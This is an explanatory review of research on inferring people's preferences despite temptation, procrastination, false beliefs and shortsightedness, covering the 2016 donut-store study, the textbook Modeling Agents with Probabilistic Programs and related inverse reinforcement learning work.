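Alice is naive. At the start, the short way to the cafe has the highest value, so she takes it, expecting to reach the cafe. When she gets next to D2, the donut is worth 3.00 and the cafe 2.80, so she goes in.

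Beth is sophisticated, so she predicts at the start that she would stop for the donut at D2 if she took the short way. She therefore values the short way at 1.00. The long way is worth 1.40 to her and going to D1 is worth 1.30, so she takes the long way. If the long way were closed, she would go straight to D1. If the cafe were worth 16 instead of 14, she would take the short way, because she would foresee resisting the donut at D2, where the cafe would be worth 3.2 to her and the donut 3.0.

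An observer who assumes that people choose what they like, with some noise, will misread both women. The observer will infer that Alice likes donuts because she ate them. The observer will correctly infer that Beth likes the cafe, where she ate, but will mistake her detour for an accident or a taste for walking.

### Beliefs that are wrong

"Ignorant" in the paper's title refers to agents who don't know all the facts. Researchers had already inferred the preferences of people with false beliefs, and Evans and colleagues were mainly interested in how false beliefs combine with the other kinds of mistake. Their agent assigns probabilities to possible states of the world, such as a 90% chance that the noodle shop is open. It revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule when it sees something relevant, like a closed sign, and chooses by averaging expected utilities over the possibilities it still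 considers.

The agent uses the same naive or sophisticated prediction when it computes that average, so it can be wrong about the noodle shop, its own willpower, both or neither.

This gives Beth's detour another explanation. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it. Perhaps she wanted noodles, walked there, found it shut, and settled for the cafe. What we can infer about her taste for noodles depends on what she believed. If she was fairly sure the shop was open, the detour suggests she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, any utility for noodles fits the detour equally well.

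### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

To run all this backwards, the researchers described an agent by five things: its prior beliefs, its utilities, its type (not discounting, naive or sophisticated), its discount strength k and its noise parameter alpha. They then applied Bayes' rule to whole agents:

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent)

This is joint inference, which weighs all the possible explanations for the behavior against one another. In the earlier example, the diner could differ only in how much a bad meal bothered them. Here, a weak will and a taste for donuts can both explain why someone gets a donut, and the calculation divides the probability between them according to how well each fits the person's whole path.

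The prior treated the five components as independent, each uniformly distributed over a limited range. Evans and colleagues replaced every continuous quantity with a list of values, tried every combination, and stored intermediate results that many combinations shared. This method gives an exact answer for the listed values, with no sampling error, but omits the values between them.

The computation needed to try every combination grows quickly, because the program has to plan a route for each candidate agent. With ten values for each of four numbers and three types of agent, there are 30,000 candidates. An extra restaurant with its own immediate and delayed utility multiplies that number by a hundred.

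The researchers used WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language, which made the models easy to write. The agent is two short functions that call each other. One chooses an action by comparing expected utilities, and the other computes an expected utility by calling the first to predict what the agent will do next. The second function passes the first the delay plus one if the agent is naive, and zero if it is sophisticated. To study a different mistake, a researcher can edit the description of the agent and leave the inference to the language. This convenience is a large part of what the researchers' background in probabilistic programming contributed to the study.

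When the researchers gave the program Alice's path, with the two donut branches identical and no false beliefs, it found that she could be either extremely noisy or naive. If she is naive, her utility for the cafe must be higher than for the donut store, because she set out for the cafe, but not so much higher that she could have walked past D2.

The utilities in the table can vary only within a narrow range. With donuts as described and k at 1, Alice's path requires a cafe utility between 10.4 and 15, and Beth's detour requires one between 13 and 15. Below 13 Beth would go to D1, and above 15 she would trust herself to take the short way. A steeper discount shifts the range, so with k at 2 Beth's detour fits a cafe utility between about 14.5 and 19.2. Evans and colleagues also found that the cafe's utility and the discount strength have to be in balance to explain the detour. An observer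 who sees one walk can learn how Beth's preferences and impatience are related, but can't determine each separately.

Observing more walks helps the program infer an agent's preferences. The paper's last example follows one agent through three episodes on slightly different maps. One map has a closed road, and on another the donut chain has a third branch. The agent eats donuts in two episodes and eats at the cafe in the other, which is identical to Beth's detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, although counting meals would suggest that it prefers donuts.

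Someone like Beth will go to a donut store whenever the map offers no safe way to the cafe, so one would expect her to have donuts for dinner on some days. Someone who prefers donuts has no reason ever to make the detour. One deliberate detour can therefore be stronger evidence of a person's preferences than two donut dinners. A model without time inconsistency has to treat the detour as noise, so it predicts that the agent's later choices will be noisy too.

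But 0.59 is not far from a half, and it depends on how common the researchers assume noisy people to be. If someone prefers donuts but chooses the cafe by accident one time in three, the chance of seeing donuts, cafe, donuts is 2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.15. For a more careful donut lover, who slips one time in twenty, the chance is about 0.045. The sloppy donut lover is more than three times as likely to produce this record, so assuming more sloppy people in the prior makes it more probable that the person just likes donuts. Evans and colleagues report that when they made high noise less likely in the prior, the probability of a preference for the cafe rose above 0.59.

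### Asking people

Alice and Beth are invented characters, shown only as paths on a grid, so the researchers had no true preferences to check the program's inferences against. They compared the inferences with those of people instead, assuming that people are good at understanding one another in simple, familiar situations. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a summary of the project for the Future of Life Institute, calls human judgment the assumed "gold standard". The three experiments had 241 participants in total, recruited through Mechanical Turk.

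In Experiment 1, each of 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier episodes in which the agent went efficiently to the vegetarian cafe, which suggested a preference for it. Each person then scored four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice, the explanations were that the donuts tempted her, she wanted variety, she preferred donuts, and the cafe was too far. For Beth, they were that she was avoiding temptation, she wanted variety, she liked the walk, and she wanted to try the noodle shop.

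Of the four explanations, temptation scored highest for Alice and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth. This is good evidence that people find both ideas natural, but weaker evidence that they would think of them on their own, because the explanations were supplied and the earlier episodes had already told participants that the agent liked the cafe. The researchers had, however, chosen the four using a pilot in which ordinary people wrote their own explanations.

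Experiment 2 left out the earlier episodes and the assurance that the agent knew the neighborhood. Thirty-one people saw Alice's path and 40 saw Beth's. The researchers changed the scenes slightly, so that the two donut branches could differ in quality in Alice's case and the noodle shop was closed in Beth's. Participants wrote explanations in their own words, which the researchers sorted into categories that the model could also represent.

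| Explanation | How the model expresses it |
|---|---|
| She didn't know the nearer donut store was open | She gives that store less than a 0.15 chance of being open |
| She wrongly thought the noodle shop was open | She gives it more than a 0.85 chance of being open |
| She likes D2 better than D1 | D2 has the higher utility |
| She gave in to temptation, or avoided it | She is naive, or sophisticated |

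Some people suggested temptation unprompted, including one who wrote of the donut shop that "The temptation was too much to fight". But false beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations, and the program also ranked them above temptation. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of utilities that temptation requires. Even if we know that Beth is sophisticated, her detour is unlikely unless her liking for the cafe falls within that range. A false belief about the noodle shop makes the same detour likely across a much wider range of utilities.

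This agreement is one of the better results in the study, because a program built to detect temptation could easily have found it everywhere. The study's stronger-sounding claim, that people and the program agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations, means less because the plot has only four categories, and the fourth is "Other". The study also compares the number of people who offered an explanation with the probability the program assigned to the behavior under that explanation, and these needn't match even if everyone reasons exactly as the program does.

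In Experiment 3, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut dinners and one detour to the cafe, and said which place the agent preferred. Of them, 54% chose the cafe. The paper compares this with the program's 0.59 and describes it as a majority agreeing with the model.

The 54% result is weak. If each person gave one answer, 54% is 27 people out of 50. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points, which includes 50%. The usual formula gives about 14 points, and 7 is roughly one standard error. If all 50 had chosen by tossing a coin, 27 or more would have picked the cafe about one time in three. The paper also gives an interval of plus or minus 0.05 for the program's 0.59, which is odd for a probability computed by trying every combination.

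Even with a larger sample, the comparison would have a problem, because the 54% is a share of people and the 0.59 is a degree of belief. If all 50 participants had reasoned exactly like the program, each would have thought the cafe somewhat more likely and, having to pick one, should have picked it, so the share would have been 100%. The two numbers should match only if people choose each answer with a probability equal to their degree of belief in it, which the study doesn't test.

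Experiment 3 is evidence against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice as the preferred one. If everyone did that, hardly anyone would have said the cafe, but about half did. The paper's claim of "little support" for the counting rule is still too strong, since the other half answered as that rule predicts. Experiment 1 also showed that people explain a detour like Beth's by temptation, and it is reasonable to think that some people in Experiment 3 made the same inference.

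In the 2016 study, people readily explained a strange path by temptation or ignorance when asked about it, but they split almost evenly when they had to use that explanation to say what the agent preferred. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites the study, along with a later one by other researchers, as showing that people have little trouble allowing for one another's poor choices. This overstates what the 2016 study found.

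### How far the method reaches

As with the moving dots, agreement with human judges doesn't show that either reading would be right about a real person. The grant application had promised a better check against people's own judgments about their preferences. The study instead asked bystanders about an invented walker, which was a sensible place to start but meant that nobody could report what they had wanted. Evans and colleagues name two priorities for further work, this check and more realistic settings.

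In a companion paper from late 2015, Evans and colleagues had already added procrastination and several forms of shortsighted planning to the same framework. The paper's most striking example, which they also included in the slides for the conference talk, is a hiker named John. He can climb a tall, spectacular peak with a small risk of death or injury, or a short and safe one. John judges the tall peak by imagining a limited number of climbs and their outcomes. If the real risk is 1% and he imagines ten climbs, about 90% of the time none of them ends badly, and he sets off as if there were no risk.

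An observer who assumes that John weighs the risk correctly must conclude that he loves the view. If he climbs the tall peak at a 1% risk of disaster, he must prefer it to the short one by at least about a hundredth of how bad a disaster would be for him. At a 10% risk, the figure is a tenth. The estimate grows with the danger, though John may only have failed to imagine that danger. According to Kumar, the companion paper shows that such misreadings can become arbitrarily bad. This is worse than the donut case for a system meant to act on a person's wishes, because the system would learn that John wants to take deadly risks.

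All of these settings are tiny, and methods that don't model biases have been applied at a much larger scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning on real behavior. Google Maps researchers used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But the approach that Rawat and Rust survey assumes that people choose rationally and that any departures from the predicted choice come from random shocks.

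A decade after the study, inverse reinforcement learning still generally assumes that people choose nearly as well as they can. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, call this a big limitation when the person is still learning how to act. For example, a driver in a new city may take a bad route for weeks before finding the good one. They propose modeling the improvement, so that a learner's early mistakes are treated as mistakes rather than preferences.

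Researchers who agree that people's errors are systematic still disagree about whether to specify those errors by hand. Schwarzer and colleagues object that real people show all the known biases at once, and many that nobody has modeled yet. The 2016 study allowed for temptation, ignorance and noise, so Fred's smoking would be hard to interpret with its model if he also underestimated his own risk of illness, as John does with the mountain. Each added bias lengthens the list of candidate agents and introduces another possible explanation for the same behavior.

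Shah, Gundotra and colleagues explored learning the biases from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Schwarzer and colleagues train a system to infer goals directly from behavior, without a model of the person, using examples of behavior paired with the goals behind it. The researcher no longer has to know how people go wrong, but someone must first collect behavior from people whose goals are already known, and the people the system is later used on must make the same kinds of mistakes. In Fred's case, someone would have to find many smokers and know in advance which of them really wanted to quit.

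## The interactive textbook on modeling agents

The 2016 study could infer a weakness for donuts because it used a few lines of code describing how a person with that weakness plans. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* teaches readers to write such code. The Future of Humanity Institute announced it as a book about building richer models of human planning that include people's biases and limited reasoning. Evans wrote it with Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, with funding from the Future of Life Institute and the technology investor Alexander Tamas. The announcement also advertised internships in AI safety and in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and reward, so the institute may have hoped to recruit some of the readers.

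Readers need some programming experience but no background in AI or psychology. They can edit and rerun the code on the page, in their browser. In the first exercise, Tom wants pizza and chooses the Italian restaurant, and readers have to change the program so that he chooses the French one.

The early chapters cover a person who makes one choice, then a series of choices, then choices that depend on facts the person doesn't know. The fourth chapter uses these models to infer a person's preferences from their choices. The fifth adds systematic mistakes to the models, and the seventh covers several people reasoning about each other.

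### Choosing as a kind of inference

Goodman and Stuhlmüller published WebPPL, the book's programming language, in 2014. According to WebPPL's *Introduction*, the part of the language without randomness is a subset of JavaScript, which web browsers can run. Programmers generally can't change a variable's value once they have set it. That rules out ordinary loops, so WebPPL functions repeat a step by calling themselves.

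The book builds everything from three operations. `Infer` takes a program with random choices and returns the probability of each possible result. `condition` throws away the runs that fail some test, as in the earlier example, which kept only the runs where exactly two of three coins land heads. `factor` makes runs more or less likely instead of throwing them away. It adds a number x to the logarithm of a run's probability, which multiplies the run's weight by exp(x), and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. If x is the number of heads among the three coins, each additional head makes a run about 2.7 times as likely. The first coin then lands heads with probability 0.73, and the probability of three tails falls from 12.5% to about 2%.

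These operations can also be used to make decisions. The program picks a restaurant for Tom at random and keeps only the runs in which he gets pizza. He is at the Italian restaurant in all of those runs, so he should go there. This method is called planning as inference because the program infers Tom's choice from the condition that he gets pizza.

This works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Tom's meal can be bad, good or spectacular, as in the first restaurant example, and the program keeps only the runs with a spectacular meal. The Italian restaurant serves those four times as often as the French one, so the program sends Tom there with probability 0.8, though the French restaurant has the higher expected utility. The book therefore replaces `condition` with `factor`:

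```
Infer({ model() {
  var place = uniformDraw(['Italian', 'French']);
  factor(alpha * expectedUtility(place));
  return place;
}})
```

The second line picks a restaurant at random, and the third weights the pick by how good it is on average. Because `factor` works on logarithms, the result is exactly the softmax rule, and Tom goes to the French restaurant 89% of the time.

Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) object to turning rewards into probabilities with an exponential. They argue that a model should state an agent's preferences as probabilities, and that rewards follow from those preferences. The choice of formula affects a model's predictions. With alpha at 1, the gap of 2.1 between Tom's options gives odds of about 8 to 1. A researcher can adjust alpha to match how often a real Tom makes that choice, but the exponential then fixes the odds for every other gap. Doubling the gap squares the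 odds, to about 67 to 1, whether or not people behave that way.

### An agent that predicts itself

When a person makes several choices in a row, the value of the first depends on the later ones. The book treats this as a problem of coordinating with one's future self. Its simplest example is an agent standing at 0 on a line of whole numbers. On each of its four turns, the agent can step left, step right or stay. Being at 3 is worth 1 and being anywhere else is worth nothing, so the agent has to step right three times in a row to gain anything.

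The first step right is worth taking only if the agent will also take the next two. The program checks this by calling the function that chooses actions, this time for an agent at 1 with three turns left. That call requires computing what an agent at 2 would do, and so on until the turns run out.

The book sets alpha at 100, so the agent is practically certain to follow through, and it steps right. If alpha were 1, the agent would step right from 2 only 58% of the time. Because it anticipates its own mistakes, getting to 2 would be worth less, and it would step right from 1 only 47% of the time. From 0 it would step right 40% of the time, not much more than the 33% expected from choosing at random.

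Planning like this quickly takes much more computation as the number of steps grows, because the number of possible sequences of moves triples with every step, reaching 59,049 after ten. But these sequences can end in only 21 places, so most of the work is repetition. For example, the agent can be back at 0 after two steps in three ways (staying twice, left then right, or right then left), and a simple program works out what to do next three times.

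The remedy is memoization, which means storing each answer the first time it is computed and looking it up afterwards. In WebPPL, the programmer wraps a function in `dp.cache`, and the running time then grows only polynomially with the number of positions and turns. Storing answers is safe here because the program stores the probabilities of the possible next actions, which are the same whenever the agent is in the same position with the same time left. In one exercise, readers work out whether the program could also store the results of the function that simulates a complete walk. It shouldn't, because every later walk from the same start would be a copy of the first.

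By storing answers, the program can plan routes through the donut-store neighborhood of the 2016 study. In the book, a man named Bob gives the vegetarian cafe a utility of 3, noodles 2 and donuts 1, and each step costs him 0.1. The cafe is seven steps away, for a net utility of 2.3, and the noodle shop is five steps away, for a net utility of 1.5, so he walks to the cafe. If each step cost 0.6, he would go to the noodle shop instead.

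The book also distinguishes randomness in the world from randomness in the person. A hiker can reach the better of two peaks by a short path along the edge of a steep hill, where a fall loses 10 units of utility and ends the hike. She takes that path when there is no chance of slipping. When every step carries a 10% chance of slipping sideways, she takes a route that is four steps longer, losing 0.1 units per step. Softmax noise, which is randomness in her choices, has much less effect on her route because it makes very harmful mistakes very rare. The book compares the softmax agent to someone who takes inefficient routes when little is at stake but chooses more carefully when a lot is.

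### Facts the agent doesn't know

Problems like Bob's are Markov decision processes, in which the agent always knows what state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process, some relevant information is hidden, and the agent may have to spend time finding it.

In one of the book's examples, a person takes a skiing vacation every year for ten years. Tahoe is always worth 1, Chile is worth 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and Switzerland is worth 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The person learns what a place is worth by visiting it once.

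Trying Chile is on average 0.5 worse than Tahoe in the first year, but it brings a one-in-ten chance of gaining 4 in every later year, an average of 0.4 a year. Over nine more years that comes to 3.6, so a patient person should go. But if the person counts each year half as much as the one before, all the later years together weigh about the same as the first. Chile then loses 0.5 and gains 0.4, so it isn't worth trying. Switzerland is worth trying, because on average it matches Tahoe in the first year and gains 0.25 in each later one.

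The two people like skiing in Chile equally, but only the patient one ever goes. An observer who doesn't know how patient they are could easily conclude that the less patient one dislikes Chile.

### A task left until the last day

The fifth chapter's main example of a misreading is about procrastination. A person has ten days to finish a task. Doing the work costs 1, and the reward comes a day later, reduced by 0.1 for each day the person has waited.

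Suppose the reward is 4. Someone who doesn't discount gains 3 by working today and 2.9 by working tomorrow, so they work today. Now suppose the person is a naive hyperbolic discounter, who doesn't foresee their own changes of mind, with a discount strength k of 2.

| Days already waited | Value of working today | Value of planning to work tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
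| 7 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 8 (last chance) | 0.07 | not possible |

Putting the work off for a day cuts its discounted cost to a third but shrinks the discounted reward by less than half. So waiting another day looks better every day until the last, when the choice is between 0.07 and nothing, and the person does the work. A sophisticated discounter with the same numbers would do it on the second day, knowing that skipping that day would mean putting it off until the fifth.

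An observer doesn't know the reward, the discounting or the noise, and sees only that the person keeps waiting. The book compares two models of this person. The Optimal model assumes that the person is consistent over time, apart from some softmax noise. The other model also allows for naive discounting. With two days left, under the Optimal model, it is almost certain that the person values the reward less than the effort of the work, and the probability that they do the work at the last minute is only 0.005. Under the model that allows discounting, that probability is about 0.2.

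Under the Optimal model, such a long wait has only two possible explanations. Either the person doesn't care about the task, or they choose more or less at random. Someone who tossed a coin every morning would wait eight days in a row only once in 256 times, so the first explanation is much more likely.

Counting roughly reproduces the other model's 0.2. The program considers eight possible rewards and five discount strengths, or 40 combinations. Ignoring noise, 16 of them produce a person who waits this long. Most of these people would never do the work, either because they don't care or because they discount so steeply that it doesn't seem worth the effort even on the last day. Only four of the 16, or 0.25, would do it at the last minute.

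Then the person does the work on the last possible day. To explain this, the Optimal model has to abruptly infer that the person values the reward highly and is also extremely erratic, having repeatedly missed a good option. The model that allows discounting raises its estimate of the reward and hardly changes its estimate of the noise. Most of us would likewise conclude that an essay mattered more to a student than we had thought if we heard that the student had stayed up all night to finish it.

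The two models would also make different predictions about the person's next deadline. An erratic person will probably finish early, since every day brings another chance of working by accident. A discounter will probably leave it until the last day again. This would be easy to check with real students, but the textbook relies on everyday intuition instead of data. Its figures also depend on the prior. Four of the five discount strengths are above zero, so the second model starts with an 80% probability that a person is a discounter.

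### Chocolate or champagne

Some mistakes come from limited time and memory. The book calls these limits cognitive bounds and says that any agent, human or machine, will have them, because the time needed to plan perfectly under uncertainty can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

A reward-myopic agent saves computation by planning only a few steps ahead. It acts as if everything will end after a fixed number of steps, then makes a new plan at the next step with the same short horizon. This often works well. In one of the book's tests, the agent looks only one step ahead while playing two slot machines, one paying 0.5 on average and the other 0.375. Over 100 plays, it earns close to what it would have if it had known which machine was better. Reward-myopic agents do poorly at tasks like climbing a mountain, which gets steadily more unpleasant until the top.

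Shortsightedness also affects what an observer can infer from a person's choices. In one example, a person repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the person thinks there is a 30% chance that it gives champagne, which is worth 20 to them. On the first turn they take the chocolate, and the observer has to infer how much they like it.

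If the person considers only one turn, the unknown option is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6, so choosing chocolate implies that it is worth more than 6 to them. With more turns, the unknown option becomes more attractive, because a lucky find can be chosen again every time afterwards. Someone who plans ahead and still takes the chocolate must therefore like it a lot. The next table applies the book's prior, in which chocolate is worth about 10 on average, to different numbers of turns. The last column allows for people who plan anywhere from one to ten turns ahead.

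| Turns in total | Least that chocolate is worth to a far-sighted person | Estimate if the person is far-sighted | Estimate if the person may be shortsighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 17.7 | 14.8 |
| 9 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 14.8 |

If the observer assumes far-sightedness, the estimate keeps climbing, though the person has taken chocolate only once. If the observer allows for shortsightedness, the estimate barely moves after the first few turns, because a shortsighted person would make the same choice however many turns remained. The textbook describes the same problem in observing how people choose restaurants or news sources, where they know some options well and have never tried others.

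A third explanation is that the person expects little of the unknown option. The textbook mentions this, but its example fixes the probability the person assigns to champagne at 30% and gives the model that number. An observer of a real person wouldn't know the number, and a lower one could explain the choice of chocolate just as well.

A related agent counts all future rewards but ignores what it will learn later. Suppose it is looking for dinner in a foreign city. It knows of one restaurant with a quality of 3. Two others are next to each other farther away, one with a quality of 5 and the other 0, but it doesn't know which is which. Anyone outside could tell by how busy they are. But the agent doesn't expect to learn anything by the time it gets there, so it values each of the two at the average, 2.5, and doesn't go. Someone watching might think it didn't care much about good food.

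### Two people looking for each other

In all these examples the agent simulates only itself. The seventh chapter, which draws on Stuhlmüller's earlier research, uses the same technique to simulate other people. According to *Social cognition* in Probabilistic Models of Cognition, `Infer` is an ordinary WebPPL function, so a programmer can put one inference inside another.

Alice and Bob want to meet but have lost their phones. There are two bars, and without considering the other person, each would go to the more popular one with probability 0.55. Alice imagines where Bob will go and keeps only the cases in which they end up in the same bar. If Bob isn't thinking about her, her probability of choosing the popular bar rises to 0.60. If he is, it rises further, because each additional layer of reasoning multiplies the odds by another 0.55/0.45. At the depth of ten that the book uses, the probability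 is about 0.98, so a slight shared preference is enough for them to coordinate without communicating.

The book leaves as an exercise the case where Alice wants to find Bob but he wants to avoid her. As the depth of reasoning increases, Alice's probability of choosing the popular bar keeps alternating between 0.60 and 0.50, and Bob's between 0.55 and 0.45. The prediction depends on where the reasoning stops, which is a problem for predicting real people because nobody knows how many layers deep they think.

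The chapter also models a tic-tac-toe player who simulates an opponent, and a listener who works out what a speaker meant. The speaker has planted three seeds and reports that "some" sprouted. Taken literally, this fits one, two or three seeds equally well. But a speaker who knew that all three had sprouted would usually say "all". With the chapter's settings, such a speaker would say "some" only 10% of the time, so the listener puts the probability that all three sprouted at about 0.05, compared with 0.33 on the literal reading.

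### A frozen language

The book was never finished. The copy of its chapters in StampyAI's dataset of writings on AI alignment includes two stubs from the missing sixth chapter, both dating from March 2016. The one on dynamic programming, the general name for reusing stored results, is empty. The other was meant to cover linear programming and maximum-margin methods for inverse reinforcement learning, but contains only a note about a possible appendix. This gap matters because the book gives readers thorough training in the Bayesian approach but little help in comparing it with the main alternative, the methods that machine learning researchers had developed for inferring rewards. The most recent chapter revisions in the dataset are from August 2019.

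WebPPL releases stopped at about the same time. GitPedia's *Webppl*, an automatically generated page about the project's code, dates the latest release to April 1, 2019. According to ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, the code last changed in May 2024, and 160 reported issues were still open.

GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*, which reproduces the maintainers' description of the textbook's website as of June 2026, says that the project was updated that month. The maintainers write that WebPPL is no longer actively maintained, so they have frozen the site on a 2019 build to keep the examples working. They also store every outside component with the site, so that the pages don't break when another service shuts down. An automatic check tests the internal links on every change. Rebuilding the WebPPL bundle would probably require an old version of the software that produced it.

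There is some evidence that teachers used the book. The *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* page from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines recommends it to people reading Goodman and Tenenbaum's textbook. The official WebPPL tutorial links to the book's introduction to the language, and both *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* and Filan's summer-school talk drew on the book. This evidence all comes from people close to the book's authors or to WebPPL, and it doesn't show how many readers worked through the book.

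The clearest use in AI safety research came from outside that circle. The SatisfIA project tries to design AI agents that don't maximize anything, because its members doubt that anyone can write down an objective that would be safe to maximize. They explain in *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* that they started with reinforcement learning but kept running into problems with the learning algorithms. Jobst Heitzig, one of the founders, then adapted the textbook's planning algorithms, which worked much better.

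A SatisfIA agent receives a target for its expected total reward and tries to hit it, not exceed it. If Tom's target were 4, he would go to the French restaurant 38% of the time and to the Italian one otherwise, since 0.38 × 5.3 + 0.62 × 3.2 is about 4. In a longer task, the agent adjusts its target after each step according to what it has received and what it can still achieve. Usually many plans hit the same target, and SatisfIA's extension of the textbook's code library chooses among them by criteria meant to make the agent safer, such as how much disorder its next action would let it cause and how much power it would keep. In spring 2024, about a dozen people were working on the project for a few hours a week and said they had no clear conclusions.

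Cognitive scientists now have a more specialized tool for writing such models. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, describe memo, a programming language with built-in words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". In WebPPL, a programmer has to use `Infer` and `factor` to model a person who wants something. Memo also runs on graphics processors, which speeds up the calculations, and several laboratories use it. Chandra and colleagues, who include Tenenbaum, use it to ask what children gain when they learn that other people can have false beliefs.

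## What machine learning researchers had in 2015 and what they lacked

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman thought that preference inference in machine learning was missing something that people with their training could supply. Their case has four steps:

1. Machine learning researchers treated departures from the best choice as random noise.
2. People depart from the best choice in patterns.
3. A noise model can therefore infer the wrong preferences, even from unlimited data.
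4. Cognitive scientists had models of those patterns, and a habit of testing their models on people.

If all four claims are true, the group added something the field lacked. Most of this is true, but machine learning researchers had already made some exceptions to the noise assumption, and the models of temptation came from outside cognitive science.

### Noise and its exceptions

Assuming that experts err at random was an improvement on the original assumption that they never err. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped Ng and Russell's requirement that the observed expert always choose optimally. They used the softmax rule instead, with a single parameter for how much the observer trusts the expert to choose well. One of the simulated experts in their tests planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than the task required. Their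 method could represent this systematic mistake only as noise.

They also suggested that poker programs could do better against imperfect human opponents by learning reward functions that included a liking for certain hands and "other idiosyncrasies". Whether a player's fondness for a bad hand is a taste or a mistake makes no difference to beating them, but it matters a lot if the aim is to help them.

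Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the approach to real people. They collected GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh, and inferred how much the drivers cared about features such as road type, speed and turns. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 trips they had held back. On average, the predicted route matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% when they predicted that the driver would take the fastest route.

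Ziebart and colleagues chose the form of the noise carefully. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them start on the same road. Applying softmax at every junction sends half the drivers down the route that starts on its own road and a quarter down each of the others. The paper instead applies the exponential formula to whole routes, so each route gets a third of the drivers. This is a better model of noise, but it still can't represent a driver who makes systematic mistakes.

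A few researchers had gone further. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, required only that no small change would improve the observed behavior, a condition met by a commuter who has perfected every detail of a bad route. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) allowed for occasional bad actions among good ones. Their method needs a majority of expert examples to identify the anomalous ones, according to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). Applied to Fred, who smokes on 29 days out of 30 while wishing to quit, it would presumably treat the smoke-free day as the mistake. A few months after the 2016 study, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson published a method that could learn from failures as well as successes, but only if someone had labeled which were which.

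Other researchers had dropped the assumption that the person knows all the relevant facts. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, credit Choi and Kim, and Chinaei and Chaib-draa, with extending inverse reinforcement learning to people who act on partial information. These extensions count the person's beliefs as part of the state they are in, which turns the problem back into a standard one. According to Laidlaw and Russell, this earlier work did not consider people who choose badly given what they believe. Evans and colleagues cite two 2014 papers on false beliefs. One is by Baker and Tenenbaum, and the other, by Panella and Gmytrasiewicz, came from AI research on groups of interacting agents.

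The noise assumption was standard in 2015, and each exception dealt with one kind of error. None could represent someone whose preferences reverse as a reward gets closer. The assumption has lasted, and researchers were still working on alternatives in May 2026, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026).

But cognitive scientists had made the same assumption. Shah and colleagues cite Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's 2005 paper on inverse planning when they describe the softmax model. The planning models in the moving-dot experiments also treated any detour that a goal couldn't explain as random error, so the 2016 study was partly correcting earlier work in its own tradition.

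### How much a noise model gets wrong

More data doesn't help. If the taxi drivers all overestimate how long left turns take, for example, the method will infer that they dislike left turns, and a navigation system built on it will keep sending them on detours they would reject if they knew the real times.

The theoretical computer scientist Paul Christiano had seen the general problem before the 2016 study appeared. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano (2015) imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer's task is to find any reasonable account of what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was wide open. If the aim is to copy a person, a more accurate model of their behavior is always better. But an AI system that is supposed to do better than the person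 has to know which parts of the behavior to throw out, and a more accurate model doesn't identify them.

Christiano expected simple error models to do well enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, which fits the Pittsburgh result. He did not expect the same for tasks like designing a city or running a company. He therefore recommended that anyone working on inverse reinforcement learning for AI control pay particular attention to modeling mistakes. Evans and colleagues were doing this, and they were more hopeful than Christiano that it would work. He thought that describing how people depart from rational pursuit of their goals was probably no easier than writing a complete model of human behavior. In his view, progress in cognitive science might settle the question, but was more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

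In 2018 Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, proved that an observer who sees only a person's behavior cannot separate the person's goals from their errors without assuming something about how the person plans.

A noise model can clearly go wrong, but this doesn't tell us how often or by how much. Shah and colleagues supplied some numbers from simulations. Their simulated people walked around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A neural network inferred the rewards from each person's behavior, and a perfect planner then used those inferred rewards to choose its own path. The score is the percentage of the best possible total that this path earned. Each network treated the person as a perfect planner, a softmax planner, or the kind of planner it had learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards.

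| Simulated person | Network assumes a perfect planner | Network assumes softmax noise | Network has learned how the person plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87 | 74 | 87 |
| Naive discounter | 86 | 74 | 91 |
| Sophisticated discounter | 88 | 77 | 92 |
| Noisy | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| Noisy and naive | 53 | 77 | 99 |
| Noisy and sophisticated | 52 | 75 | 99 |

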